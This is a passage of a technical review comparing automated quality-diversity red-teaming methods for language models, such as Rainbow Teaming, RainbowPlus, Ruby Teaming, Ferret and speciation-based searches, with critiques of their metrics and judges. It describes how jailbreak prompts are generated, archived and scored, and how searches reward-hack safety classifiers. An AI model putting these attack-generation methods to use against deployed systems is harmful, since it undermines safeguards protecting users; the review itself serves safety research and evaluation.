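Even so, a 43-point gap is hard to explain without many misplaced prompts. The 7B mutator evidently often strayed from the requested category, and the filter corrected much of this. The share of wrong labels is unknown because the gap also includes disagreements over harm. Asking human raters to name the category of each response would have separated the two causes.

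The filter had mixed effects when the team tried each archive's prompts on models other than the archive's original target. The average success rate on these models, as judged by Llama Guard 2, rose from 31% to about 39% with the filter. But the prompts found against Llama 3-Instruct 8B did worse with the filter on all three sizes of Llama 2-chat. On the 13B version, their success rate fell from 26% to 11%.

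### Measuring the labels afterwards

Wang and colleagues' system, QDRT, trains several language models to write attacks and gives each one a specific risk and style to target. It then uses classifiers to place every prompt in the grid, regardless of the risk and style requested. Rainbow Teaming was designed to avoid this classification step.

In QDRT, Llama Guard 3 assigns a probability to each risk category based on the prompt and the target's response. Another language model assigns a probability to each style based on the prompt alone. The prompt then goes in the cell for the most probable risk category and style. If an attacker is meant to write a fraud prompt with misspellings but produces a hacking prompt in slang, the prompt goes in the cell for slang and the risk category that covers hacking.

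The risk classifier reads the response as well as the prompt, so its label describes the harm the attacker obtained, which may differ from the harm it requested. The same prompt can therefore belong to different cells for different target models. This is useful for diagnosing one model, but it makes two models' archives harder to compare prompt by prompt.

The team also ran Rainbow Teaming and sorted its prompts with these classifiers. Rainbow Teaming fills cells almost automatically when labels are chosen in advance, but under the classifiers' labels its prompts covered only 40% of the 154 cells for Llama 3.1 8B, 46% for Qwen2.5 7B and 66% for Gemma 2 9B. Ruby Teaming, a successor that adds a memory of earlier attacks, reached 58%, 54% and 82%. QDRT reached between 96% and 98%.

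A rough calculation helps to interpret the lower figures. Suppose that a search produced one prompt for each of the 154 cells, and that the classifiers then placed the prompts completely at random. Some cells would receive several prompts and others none, and the expected share of filled cells would be

1 − (1 − 1/154)¹⁵⁴ ≈ 63%.

If the reported figures describe only the final archives, the 40% and 46% are lower than random placement would give, so the prompts must have clustered in some categories even though the procedure requested all of them.

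The comparison between Rainbow Teaming and QDRT is not entirely fair. A trained attacker can keep writing prompts until it reaches most cells, whereas a Rainbow Teaming archive has one prompt per requested cell. QDRT's training also rewards an attacker when the classifiers detect the requested risk and style, so the same classifiers help train the attackers and then measure their variety.

Classifier error also remains a problem, especially for styles. Wang and colleagues knew of no specialized classifier for attack styles, so they asked general-purpose models to choose one from a list. They used Llama 3.2 3B in a first set of experiments and GPT-4.1 in the main comparison. Each prompt gets only its most probable style, so a prompt that mixes role play and slang is still labeled with only one of them.

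To check whether the results depended on GPT-4.1, the team had another model, Qwen3.6 35B, relabel the styles. They recalculated the QD-Score, the sum of the harmfulness scores of the best prompt in each filled cell. QDRT's score fell by 6% for Llama 3.1 8B, 2% for Gemma 2 9B and 10% for Qwen2.5 7B. It stayed well above the scores of the two other methods for training attackers, which also fell.

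This is decent evidence that QDRT's prompts are varied, but not that their individual labels are correct. If Qwen had swapped the slang and dialect labels on every such prompt, the QD-Score would have been the same. A more direct test would count how often the two models assigned the same style, or compare their labels with people's. Wang and colleagues suggest using human feedback to train or test style judges in future work.

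### Building prompts from labelled parts

A search does not have to classify a prompt's text if it assembles the prompt from parts that are already labeled. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) does this with a grid whose axes are attack strategy, encoding method and prompt length. Each axis has six values, which makes 216 cells. The grid has no axis for the kind of harm because every prompt contains the same generic placeholder request.

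The search evolves a short record that lists a strategy, an encoding and a few other components. A program uses templates to turn the record into a prompt. The search places the prompt in the grid by copying the strategy and encoding from the record and measuring the prompt's length. This prevents the kind of mismatch between labels and text that Ferret's experiment revealed.

A prompt's labels in the grid can describe the attack poorly. A record may include a secondary strategy, which doesn't affect the prompt's place in the grid. One of the six strategies is called multi-turn, but it only imitates a longer conversation within a single message to the target.

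Mitra tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral-small-2, an open coding model that Mitra says has no dedicated safety training. The experiments ran in January 2026, but the three commercial models date from 2024 and early 2025. The search kept 30 prompts per generation for 30 generations (20 for Devstral) and filled 36 of the 216 cells. Many of the other cells may be empty because of the length axis. With one fixed request and a set of templates, the strategy and encoding largely determine a prompt's length, so some combinations probably can't occur.

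The best fitness was 1.0 for Devstral, 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and 0.4 for Claude. These scores are crude. The judge looks for common refusal phrases and, according to the method's description, gives 1 for compliance, 0.4 for an ambiguous response and 0 for a refusal. That scale doesn't explain the scores of 0.8. Mitra checked 50 responses by hand and estimated that the judge had misclassified about 12%, mostly by marking ambiguous responses as refusals.

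Claude's responses scored 0.4 for all six strategies. The full paper calls them ambiguous, while the conference abstract of *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* describes "robust refusal". Because the scores were nearly all the same, they couldn't guide the search toward prompts that were closer to working. The request was a placeholder, so even a score of 1.0 shows only that the target went along with the framing, not that it would help with a particular crime.

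Rainbow Teaming used a fixed grid with named categories, which a person can read as easily as Mitra's. Mitra presents the newer grid as easier to interpret, but misdescribes Rainbow Teaming as searching over a learned embedding space (a numerical representation of meaning that a model learns from text). The two grids differ in what each cell holds. In Mitra's archive, each cell holds a recipe, so a developer can change the encoding without changing the strategy. Rainbow Teaming stores free text, which is harder to take apart but can express attacks that no template contains.

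### Groups instead of cells

Two studies from 2026 replace the grid with groups that form based on how similar the prompts are, an approach known in evolutionary computing as speciation. Nobody has to list risks or styles beforehand, so in principle a new kind of attack can start its own group.

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, presented a system called ToxSearch-S at the GECCO conference. Each species has a leader, which is its fittest member. A new prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the leader, and otherwise waits in a reserve pool where new species can form. The distance between prompts u and v is

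d(u, v) = 0.7 × d_text(u, v) + 0.3 × d_response(u, v).

The first term compares the meanings of the prompts using embeddings. The second compares the target's responses using eight scores from Perspective, Google's tool for detecting toxic language. If two prompts differ by 0.2 in meaning and 0.3 in their responses, their distance is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.23. This is below the threshold of 0.25, so they could belong to the same species.

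The search keeps at most 25 prompts per species, merges species whose leaders are close together, and stops breeding from a species that hasn't improved for seven generations. It chooses parents by species, sometimes from one and sometimes from several, so a lower-scoring species can keep evolving, much as a low-scoring cell keeps its elite in MAP-Elites.

Over five runs of 50 generations, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and prompt writer, ToxSearch-S reached a peak toxicity of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the same search without species. The median of its ten most toxic results was 0.66, compared with 0.45. The 95th percentile was nearly the same, at 0.30 with species and 0.31 without. The benefit was in a small number of extreme cases, and five runs are weak evidence for it. Shelar and Desell did not compare their method with a MAP-Elites archive, so the study can't show whether species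 work better than cells.

Each run produced 12 to 28 species. On average, leaders of different species were 1.93 times as far apart as prompts within a species. This shows that the grouping worked as designed, but not that it found meaningfully different attacks, because the search used the same kind of distance to form the groups.

The same researchers tested this weakness in November 2026. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* compares two ways of measuring similarity and two ways of forming groups. One measure uses text embeddings alone. The other uses a model that predicts whether one text implies another, and treats two prompts as similar if each seems to imply the other:

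d(p, q) = 1 − ½ [P(p implies q) + P(q implies p)].

Under the leader rule, a prompt can join a group only if it is close to the group's leader. Under the density rule, it can join by being close to other members in a sufficiently crowded part of the group. The density rule therefore allows chains, where A resembles B, B resembles C, and all three can end up together even when A and C have nothing in common.

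The researchers first grouped 3,139 existing prompts to see how often a species contained prompts on the wrong topic. They then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run and Llama 3.1 8B as the target. Fitness was the illicit-content score from OpenAI's moderation tool, with a penalty for refusals.

| Similarity and grouping | Off-topic members, existing prompts | Median number of species, new runs | Median share in largest species | Median fitness of top 50 |
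|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader | 0.14% | 89 | 4% | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, density | 1.7% | 55 | 20.5% | 0.80 |
| Implication, leader | 6.6% | 60.5 | 7% | 0.63 |
| Implication, density | 80.6% | 2 | 99.5% | 0.80 |
| No species | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 0.60 |

The last combination of similarity and grouping produced almost meaningless groups. Most of its species mixed unrelated topics, and in four of the ten runs every grouped prompt belonged to a single species. It still tied for the highest fitness, so a developer who looked only at fitness would miss the problem.

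The advantage of density grouping over leader grouping is uncertain. The estimated difference in fitness was 0.05 with embeddings (95% interval from −0.11 to 0.22) and 0.16 with the implication measure (95% interval from just below zero to 0.32). The versions also differed in which prompts they kept as possible parents, so the grouping rule may not explain all of the difference. The best prompts became less varied during the search in every version, and neither grouping rule consistently slowed this.

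Embeddings with density grouping had the best combination of fitness and range. Across the ten runs, 21 species had a best prompt scoring above 0.9, and together they covered 20 topics. With the implication measure, most prompts scoring above 0.9 belonged to no species. Of these 70 ungrouped prompts, 34 traced back to the same starting prompt.

Species have no labels chosen in advance, so a prompt can't be placed under the wrong one. But someone still has to work out what each species contains. To label the 3,139 existing prompts by topic, the researchers traced each prompt's ancestry, compared the prompt with the starting prompts using a second embedding model, and reviewed 1,492 unclear or new cases by hand. These labels still depend on the starting prompts, so choosing those prompts plays part of the role that choosing categories plays in a grid.

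Rainbow Teaming's grid records attack style as well as topic. The November study did not test whether its species separate attack styles, and embeddings may well group a role-play request with a plain request for the same thing. A developer could then learn which topics are a problem without learning which attack styles work.

Comparing models also becomes harder. A fixed grid has a cell for fraud even if the search finds no fraud prompts, and a developer can check that cell again after retraining the model. Species form anew in each run, and a kind of attack that the search never found has no species to show that it is missing.

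## How many prompts each cell keeps

Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell, so Samvelyan and colleagues had to build 15 archives of 100 prompts each to get 1,500 prompts for training data. Under this rule, the search also discards working attacks, because it keeps replacing prompts even after it has filled the archive with successful ones.

Ruby Teaming (June 2024) stores a few of each cell's past winning prompts and gives them to the mutator. RainbowPlus (April 2025) adds new prompts to a cell without replacing the old ones.

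### One lucky response can win a cell

Rainbow Teaming judges each prompt by a single response, so luck can determine which prompt holds a cell. Suppose ten prompts compete for a cell, and each has a 10% chance of getting a harmful response. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The winning prompt then looks like a good attack, though it fails nine times out of ten. If a prompt that works 80% of the time arrives later, just one of its responses is compared with the stored response.

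Samvelyan and colleagues report a check that limits how common such flukes can be. They put each archive's prompts to its own target again, four times each, and counted a prompt as successful if Llama Guard marked any of the four responses as unsafe. Between 90% and 96% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the target. If every prompt worked with probability p on each try, the share that succeeded would be

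1 − (1 − p)⁴.

With p = 0.1 this gives only 34%, so most of the elites must succeed more often than that. But p = 0.53 is enough for 95%, so the result is compatible with an archive full of prompts that fail nearly half the time.

### Deep grids

Robotics researchers had already run into the same problem with MAP-Elites. A robot's sensors and movements vary between trials, so a mediocre controller can score well once and then keep better ones out of its cell. Testing each controller repeatedly gives more reliable scores but takes many trials, because averaging N tests reduces the typical error only by a factor of √N, so 50 tests make a score about seven times as precise.

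Justesen and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2019 that needs fewer tests. It retests an elite whenever a challenger loses to it, and a challenger replaces the elite only if it still scores higher after being tested as many times. Rainbow Teaming could adopt part of this scheme by sampling a new response from the target to the elite's prompt at each comparison, which would add one model call to the seven in each iteration.

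Another approach, from Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, tests each solution only once but lets every cell hold up to 50 of them. It changes MAP-Elites in two places:

- To choose a parent, the search first picks a filled cell at random, then picks one of its solutions with probability proportional to fitness.
- A new solution always enters its cell. If the cell is full, the newcomer replaces a randomly chosen occupant, whatever their scores.

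Random replacement can delete the best solution in a cell, but it works because small mutations produce children that behave much like their parents. A solution that is really good keeps producing good children in the same cell, and they gradually fill it. If a solution was only lucky in its evaluation, its children are mediocre or land in other cells, and its descendants die out. Keeping a population in each cell therefore filters out lucky solutions without testing each one repeatedly.

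Flageat and Cully compared the methods on a mathematical test function, a simulated robot arm and a simulated six-legged robot, with noise added to both the fitness and the descriptor. Under ordinary MAP-Elites, fewer than 20% of the elites were in the right cell when retested. With deep grids, about 80% of the cells were right. The gain in solution quality was smaller. Deep grids used a mutation rate tuned for them, while the other methods used a standard one.

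Rainbow Teaming could not simply adopt this design, because its children are not near-copies of their parents. It always sends a child to a different cell from the parent's, and its filter rejects candidates whose wording is too close to the parent's. A deep cell would therefore fill with unrelated prompts from all over the grid, which would give little evidence of whether any one of them works reliably. The robot experiments also made far more attempts. The first two tasks used 20 million evaluations on about 10,000 cells, or 2,000 per cell, while a typical Rainbow Teaming run makes a few hundred.

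### Ruby Teaming's memory

Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *Ruby Teaming*, give each cell a memory of the last k prompts that won it, each with a written critique. Their main experiments use k = 3. The search otherwise runs much like Rainbow Teaming, with two additions:

- When the mutator rewrites a prompt for the attack style, its instructions include the prompts and critiques from the destination cell's memory. It does not see them during the earlier rewrite for the risk category.
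- When a candidate wins a cell, a critic model writes a short paragraph on how well the prompt drew out the cell's kind of harm. The prompt and critique enter the memory, and the oldest pair drops out.

The grid has 110 cells (11 risk categories by ten attack styles), so a finished archive holds at most 110 prompts with or without the memory. With k = 3, the memory can hold up to 330 prompts across all cells, but these serve only as examples for the mutator.

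Ruby Teaming's success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B, a model from 2023, peaked at 74% (81 prompts) after about 2,000 of its 3,000 iterations, compared with 54% (59 prompts) for Rainbow Teaming. Mistral 7B served as mutator, judge and critic. Toh and colleagues blame the small mutator for their failure to reproduce the original Rainbow Teaming results, which were above 90%.

Specialized advice and privacy account for 13 of the 22 extra successes. Specialized advice rose from zero of ten to seven, and privacy from three to nine. Violent crimes stayed at four, and child sexual exploitation at zero.

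This pattern suggests the critiques may help mainly by keeping the mutator on topic. The evaluator, Llama Guard 2, counts a success only if the response violates the cell's risk category, and the critic judges each response against that same category. In *Ferret*'s similar search against the same target, a plain category filter brought a larger gain without any memory. Toh and colleagues did not test a memory of prompts without critiques, so nobody knows how much the past prompts contribute by themselves.

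The team turned off random sampling in the target model, so in these experiments the same prompt always gets the same response. The memory therefore doesn't serve to correct for prompts that succeed by chance either.

A longer memory did not help. After 1,000 iterations, the success rates were:

| Prompts remembered per cell (k) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 49% |

The gap between k = 2 and k = 3 is about three prompts out of 110, which could easily be chance. The drop at k = 4 is about 18 prompts and less likely to be chance, although Toh and colleagues report no repeated runs. They don't explain the drop and only treat k as a setting to tune. A 7B model may follow long instructions badly, or four examples of what worked before may keep its new prompts too close to old ideas. Rainbow Teaming without any memory was at about 52% after 2,000 iterations, so a badly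 chosen k might cancel most of the benefit of memory.

### RainbowPlus keeps everything above a threshold

Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, replace the contest for a cell with an entrance test. If G[z] is the set of prompts in cell z, and f(x′) is a safety classifier's probability that the response to candidate x′ is unsafe, the rule is

G[z] ← G[z] ∪ {x′ : f(x′) > 0.6}.

Every candidate that scores above 0.6 joins the cell and stays there. Suppose a cell holds prompts with scores of 0.65 and 0.90, and a new batch scores 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80. The cell ends up with four prompts. MAP-Elites would have kept only the prompt that scored 0.90 and discarded the whole batch.

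Under this rule, a lucky prompt can no longer block a better one, but it is never retested and can keep producing children for the rest of the run. Suppose a cell receives 200 candidates, of which ten work 80% of the time and 190 work 10% of the time. About eight of the good ones and 19 of the weak ones will pass a single test. If retested, the stored prompts would succeed only about 31% of the time on average. Deep grids avoid this build-up of weak prompts by constantly deleting old occupants.

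RainbowPlus also chooses parents differently from deep grids. According to its pseudocode, it draws uniformly from all stored prompts, so a cell with 200 prompts supplies a parent 20 times as often as a cell with 10. In deep grids, Flageat and Cully pick the cell first to stop crowded regions from dominating. RainbowPlus partly offsets its bias toward crowded cells by choosing destination cells evenly, but it drops Rainbow Teaming's preference for weak cells.

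In the main experiments, the mutator (Qwen2.5 3B) wrote 20 candidates per iteration for 1,000 iterations. The targets were four open models from 2024, and the team ran each search from six different sets of starting prompts. The averages are:

| Target | Prompts stored by RainbowPlus | Hours, Rainbow Teaming | Hours, RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,100 | 14.81 | 10.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7,165 | 1.21 | 8.40 |
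| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,370 | 8.82 | 4.80 |
| Ministral 8B | 10,418 | 2.45 | 6.64 |

Rainbow Teaming ends with 100 prompts in each case, which is why the paper's headline comparison is 10,418 against 100. The ratio mostly reflects the storage rules. Rainbow Teaming would end with 100 prompts against any target and after any number of iterations, whereas RainbowPlus's total would probably about double if it ran for twice as long. The share of candidates stored is more informative. RainbowPlus writes at most 20,000 candidates, at 20 per iteration, so at least 52% passed the test against Ministral and at least 32% against Qwen.

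RainbowPlus ran faster on two targets and slower on the other two. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the targets' different response speeds and to the extra work of evaluating many prompts at once.

### Comparing one prompt per cell

A success rate over 10,000 prompts is hard to compare with one over 100. In the larger archive, a cell with 300 prompts counts 100 times as much as a cell with three, so a few easy categories could keep the average high. Dang and colleagues therefore also report two variants that reduce the finished archive to one prompt per cell, either the one with the median fitness or the one with the highest.

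Averaged over the six sets of starting prompts, with Llama Guard 3 8B as evaluator, the success rates are:

| Target | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, all prompts | RainbowPlus, median | RainbowPlus, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 71% | 74% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 77% | 75% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% | 82% | 82% | 92% |
| Ministral 8B | 59% | 88% | 92% | 96% |

The median variant scores about the same as the full archive, so crowded cells don't seem to distort the average much. The median variant also beats Rainbow Teaming by at least 33 points on every target. The maximum variant scores higher still, as expected from picking the top scorer out of dozens.

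The abstract of *RainbowPlus* reports the 10,418 prompts together with a success rate of 95.55% on Ministral, but the two figures come from different archives. The success rate is for the maximum variant, which keeps one prompt per cell. With the same starting prompts, the full archive scored 87.39%.

Even with the one-per-cell variants, the two methods aren't compared under equal conditions. Dang and colleagues define standard Rainbow Teaming as writing one candidate per iteration. If their baseline did so, it made 1,000 attempts, or about ten per cell, while RainbowPlus made up to 20,000. The original Rainbow Teaming experiments averaged 320 attempts per cell. To save memory, the team also used each target as the judge in its own Rainbow Teaming run, while RainbowPlus used a dedicated safety classifier.

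The entrance test also changes the meaning of the success rate. A Rainbow Teaming archive contains failures, because a cell keeps its best prompt even if the target refuses it. RainbowPlus stores only prompts that a classifier has already scored as unsafe. Its success rate is largely a measure of how often a second, larger classifier from the same family agrees with the first. An experiment with different thresholds makes this visible. It ran for 50 iterations against Llama 2 7B Chat, and the last column multiplies the two before it:

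| Threshold | Prompts stored | Success rate | Successful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 210 | 66% | 139 |
| 0.4 | 159 | 81% | 129 |
| 0.6 | 133 | 89% | 118 |
| 0.8 | 102 | 94% | 96 |

Raising the threshold lifts the success rate from 66% to 94% while the number of successful prompts falls by almost a third.

### HarmBench

Dang and colleagues also tested RainbowPlus on HarmBench, a public set of 400 specific malicious requests. Each request counts once, however many prompts get the target model to fulfil it. Over 12 models, RainbowPlus succeeded on an average of 81.1% of requests. The best earlier method, AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of attack strategies, averaged 77.2%. RainbowPlus took 1.45 hours on average, and AutoDAN-Turbo took 13.50.

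Nearly all of the 3.9-point lead comes from Llama 2 7B Chat, on which RainbowPlus reached 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. Without that model, the averages are 81.3% and 80.9%. Most of the 12 are small open models from 2023 on which both methods scored above 90%. They scored much lower on the two commercial models. RainbowPlus reached 29.0% on GPT-4o Mini, against 26.8% for AutoDAN-Turbo, and 6.0% on GPT-4.1 Nano, against 20.5%. The AutoDAN-Turbo figures for the ten open models come from earlier papers, so some of the differences may reflect different test conditions.

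This comparison provides almost no evidence about archive capacity, because the search apparently never drew parent prompts from its archive. RainbowPlus first works through its seed prompts, one per iteration, and only then selects parents from the archive. Here it had 400 seeds and stopped after 400 iterations. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that this iteration limit prevents it from building on earlier prompts, and suggest that it might otherwise have done better.

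The HarmBench test therefore measures how often at least one of ten rewrites of a request succeeds. If each rewrite had an independent 15% chance, at least one of the ten would succeed 80% of the time. Needing only one success in ten also helps to explain the short runtime.

### Capacity or more candidates?

RainbowPlus changes both how many prompts each cell keeps and how many candidates the search writes, so either could explain its results. A search can write more candidates without keeping more prompts per cell. It can write 20, score them all and keep only the best one, much as *Ferret* does. Running RainbowPlus this way would show what the larger cells add, but the paper has no such test. Dang and colleagues argue that the two changes belong together because comparing each candidate with every stored prompt would be too slow.

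It does vary the number of candidates, over 50 iterations against Llama 2 7B Chat with three runs per setting:

| Candidates per iteration | Prompts stored | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 80% |
| 5 | 67 | 82% |
| 10 | 120 | 91% |
| 20 | 277 | 90% |
| 30 | 429 | 87% |

In every row, between 24% and 29% of all candidates are stored. The archive therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and a bigger batch doesn't noticeably improve each candidate's odds. With a single candidate per iteration, the success rate is already 80%, although it varied a good deal between runs. All five settings use cells without a limit, so the table can't separate the effects of the two changes.

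One result from the main experiments comes closer to comparing the two methods on an equal number of candidates. With one set of starting prompts, the maximum variant of RainbowPlus reached 80% against Ministral after 50 iterations, when it had written 1,000 candidates. Rainbow Teaming levelled off at around 60% after 1,000 iterations. If Rainbow Teaming wrote one candidate per iteration, it had also written 1,000, and RainbowPlus did clearly better with the same number of attempts.

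Larger cells can hardly explain the early lead, though. After 50 iterations, RainbowPlus was still working through its 100 seed prompts and had not yet drawn a parent from the archive. With destinations chosen at random, it would have visited only about 40 of the 100 cells, and unvisited cells don't count against its success rate. The lead more likely comes from making 20 attempts at each visited cell and picking the winner with a dedicated classifier.

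### Do more prompts mean more weaknesses?

Anyone with access to a language model can use it to write variations on existing attacks. Toh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for five variations on each of Ruby Teaming's 81 successful prompts, keeping the risk category and attack style. They obtained 271 new prompts, and 61% of them worked. This added about 165 successful attacks, tripling the collection without further search, but the number of distinct weaknesses probably did not triple.

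RainbowPlus does little to stop its cells from filling with such variations. Every prompt in a cell is generated from the same instruction, to write about one risk in one style, and each batch of 20 comes from one parent. The similarity filter compares candidates with that parent, not with the prompts already in the cell. In the pseudocode, the whole batch passes if one candidate is different enough from the parent. The 10,418 prompts are "unique" in that no two are identical.

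Dang and colleagues measured diversity only on the maximum variant, which has one prompt per cell, because the calculation was too slow for the full archive. On a scale where 1 means no shared wording, this variant scored between 0.79 and 0.85, and Rainbow Teaming scored between 0.83 and 0.85. They conclude that RainbowPlus keeps its diversity while producing 100 times as many prompts. But scoring one prompt per cell only measures how much the cells differ, so the score would be the same if every cell held 100 near-copies of one prompt. Scoring a random sample of a few hundred prompts from the full archive would have been quick and much more informative.

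The paper also plots the prompts in two dimensions by meaning, and those from RainbowPlus cover a wider area. This is weak evidence, since thousands of points will usually cover a wider area than 100, even when they come from the same source.

Near-copies can fill an archive even when each cell holds only one prompt. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, also rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A standard compression program could shrink the unfiltered archive to about a sixth of its size, compared with a third for the filtered archive. Near-copies have even more room to accumulate when a search stores every prompt.

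A direct test would be to train the target model to refuse half of the prompts in a cell and then try the other half. If those stop working too, the cell's prompts probably all exploited the same weakness in different wordings. RainbowPlus has not been tested this way.

The closest evidence comes from the gridless searches in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*. The leader versions limit each species to 25 prompts and stop using the rest as parents, while the density versions have no limit. Keeping everything did not reliably make the 50 best prompts more varied, but the grouping rules also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity.

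Counting species was no better than counting prompts. In the version with the most species, a median of two species per run contained a prompt scoring at least 0.8, compared with three in a version with far fewer species. The 70 ungrouped prompts that scored above 0.9 under the implication measure covered only seven topics.

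## How candidates are judged: preferences, scores and reward models

A search that tries hundreds of prompts per cell needs an automatic way to choose among them. Rainbow Teaming compares two responses and keeps the prompt that drew the worse one. RainbowPlus scores each response separately and keeps every prompt above a threshold. Ferret tried both approaches and also trained a model specifically to choose among prompts.

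The choice of judge matters because every automatic judge makes mistakes. A search that uses the same judge to select candidates thousands of times accumulates prompts that the judge wrongly favors, along with real attacks.

### The case for comparing responses

The first of three reasons Samvelyan and colleagues give for using comparisons instead of scores is that comparisons agree better with people's judgments. The evidence for this comes from Zheng and colleagues (2023), who studied the general quality of chatbot answers. Samvelyan and colleagues did not test whether Llama 2 70B, the judge in the search, agrees with people about which of two responses is more harmful.

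Another reason is that a search can exploit errors in a score, which is known as reward hacking. Suppose a classifier gives a near-perfect score to 2% of harmless responses, and the target refuses all 240 candidates for a cell. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98²⁴⁰, or about 99%. Since the search keeps the highest-scoring candidate, the misjudged prompt stays in the cell, and almost no later candidate can replace it. A pairwise judge also makes mistakes, but a prompt that wins by mistake has to win again against each later challenger. It keeps the cell for long only if something about its response causes the judge to err every time.

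The last reason is that a fixed scale has a ceiling. If the elite's response has a 0.999 probability of being unsafe, a far more detailed and dangerous response can hardly score higher, but a judge that sees both can still tell them apart.

A judge comparing responses may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so a series of wins doesn't guarantee progress. Comparisons also don't measure how harmful a response is overall, so Rainbow Teaming still needs Llama Guard's scores to find the cells with weak prompts.

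Voting twice in each order cancels out a bias towards whichever response comes first, but random errors cancel less reliably. If two responses are equally harmful and each vote is a coin flip, the candidate wins at least three of the four votes 5/16 (31%) of the time.

Comparing two responses also makes no sense for some tasks. In the trivia experiment, the target can answer two questions wrongly without either answer being clearly worse. The judge therefore compares the target's answer with a larger model's answer to the same question. A question enters its cell with fitness 1 if the judge finds the question factual and the larger model's answer better. Otherwise it can only fill an empty cell, with fitness 0.1, where it may serve as a parent for better questions.

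### Replacing the judge with a score

To test their use of a judge, Samvelyan and colleagues ran a version of Rainbow Teaming without one. A candidate replaces the elite if Llama Guard gives the target's response to the candidate a higher probability of being unsafe than its response to the elite. The target was Llama 2-chat 7B. The success rates aren't comparable with the main results because the team used different starting prompts and slightly different mutator instructions.

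The version guided by Llama Guard had a higher success rate than the standard version when Llama Guard was the evaluator, and a lower one when GPT-4 was. The team also read the prompts and found those from the Llama Guard version to be of lower quality. Its archive almost stopped changing once the scores approached 1, while the standard version, which uses a judge, kept replacing prompts even after successful ones had filled its archive.

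The disagreement between the evaluators is good evidence of reward hacking. If the prompts had become more effective, both success rates should have risen.

The continuing updates are weaker evidence. The team takes them as a sign that the judge was still improving the archive, but the judge's instructions require it to pick the more harmful response and don't allow a tie. By the coin-flip calculation above, almost a third of candidates that are no better than the elite could replace it by luck, so an archive can keep changing without improving. Human raters could compare the elites from iterations 1,000 and 2,000 to check whether the later ones really drew more harmful responses from the target.

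The experiment also replaces comparisons with scores at the same time as it replaces Llama 2 70B with Llama Guard, which is also one of the two evaluators. A search guided by scores from Llama 2 70B would have separated the effect of scoring from the effect of using the same model to select and evaluate. Ferret's experiments help fill this gap.

### Ferret's four scorers

*Ferret*, from the group behind Ruby Teaming, came out in August 2024 and appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-technology conference, in November 2025. It writes five candidates for a cell, while Rainbow Teaming writes one. The target responds to them, and the category filter removes those that Llama Guard 2 assigns to the wrong kind of risk. A scorer then picks the best remaining candidate, which replaces the elite if it scores higher or wins the comparison.

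The team tested four scorers:

- **Llama Guard 2.** The classifier estimates how likely each candidate is to be unsafe, and the highest probability wins.
- **Pairwise judge.** Mistral 7B compares each candidate with the elite and drops the losers. The rest then compete in pairs until one is left.
- **Judge and Llama Guard 2.** Mistral again drops the candidates that lose to the elite, and Llama Guard 2 picks the highest-scoring one from the rest.
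- **Reward model.** A fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B scores the harmfulness of each candidate.

The pairwise judge requires the most computation. If all five candidates beat the elite, it makes nine comparisons, five with the elite and four in the knockout, and each takes several votes. A scorer evaluates only the five candidates and can reuse the elite's stored score.

A reward model is a language model that outputs a number r instead of text. Developers usually train one on pairs in which one item is marked as preferred, using the formula

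P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A and B have the same score, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred item in each pair tends to get the higher score. The model learns from comparisons but afterwards scores each candidate separately. Its scores have no fixed maximum, so the ceiling that stopped the updates in the Llama Guard experiment doesn't apply.

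The Ferret team made the training pairs by running Rainbow Teaming with five candidates per iteration, using Mistral and Llama Guard as scorers. In each iteration, the team sorted the five candidates and the current elite from most to least harmful. Suppose the order is

m2, m4, m1, e, m5, m3

where e is the elite and the others are candidates. Each item then forms a pair with the next one, which gives (m2, m4), (m4, m1), (m1, e), (e, m5) and (m5, m3). The first item in each pair is the preferred one, meaning the more harmful.

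Six items could form 15 pairs, but most of the other ten add little because the order already implies them. For example, m2 should beat m1 because it beats m4, and m4 beats m1. The drawback of using only neighbours is that they are the closest in harmfulness, so an automatic judge is most likely to misorder them. No person labelled the pairs, so the reward model learned to imitate Mistral and Llama Guard, and probably picked up any error they share.

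### Which scorer worked best

The targets were again Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. Llama Guard 2 (LG2 in the table) counts only harm in the cell's own category, while GPT-4 also counts other kinds of harm.

| Scorer | Llama 2, LG2 | Llama 2, GPT-4 | Llama 3, LG2 | Llama 3, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming with category filter | 89% | 81% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 76% |
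| Pairwise judge | 97% | 75% | 99% | 89% |
| Judge and Llama Guard 2 | 94% | 91% | 95% | 80% |
| Reward model | 95% | 95% | 94% | 89% |

When Llama Guard 2 both picks the candidates and judges the finished archive, the archive gets a perfect success rate. But GPT-4 gives that archive a lower success rate than it gives the one from the simpler search in the first row. The Ferret team suspects overfitting to Llama Guard 2, as in the Rainbow Teaming experiment.

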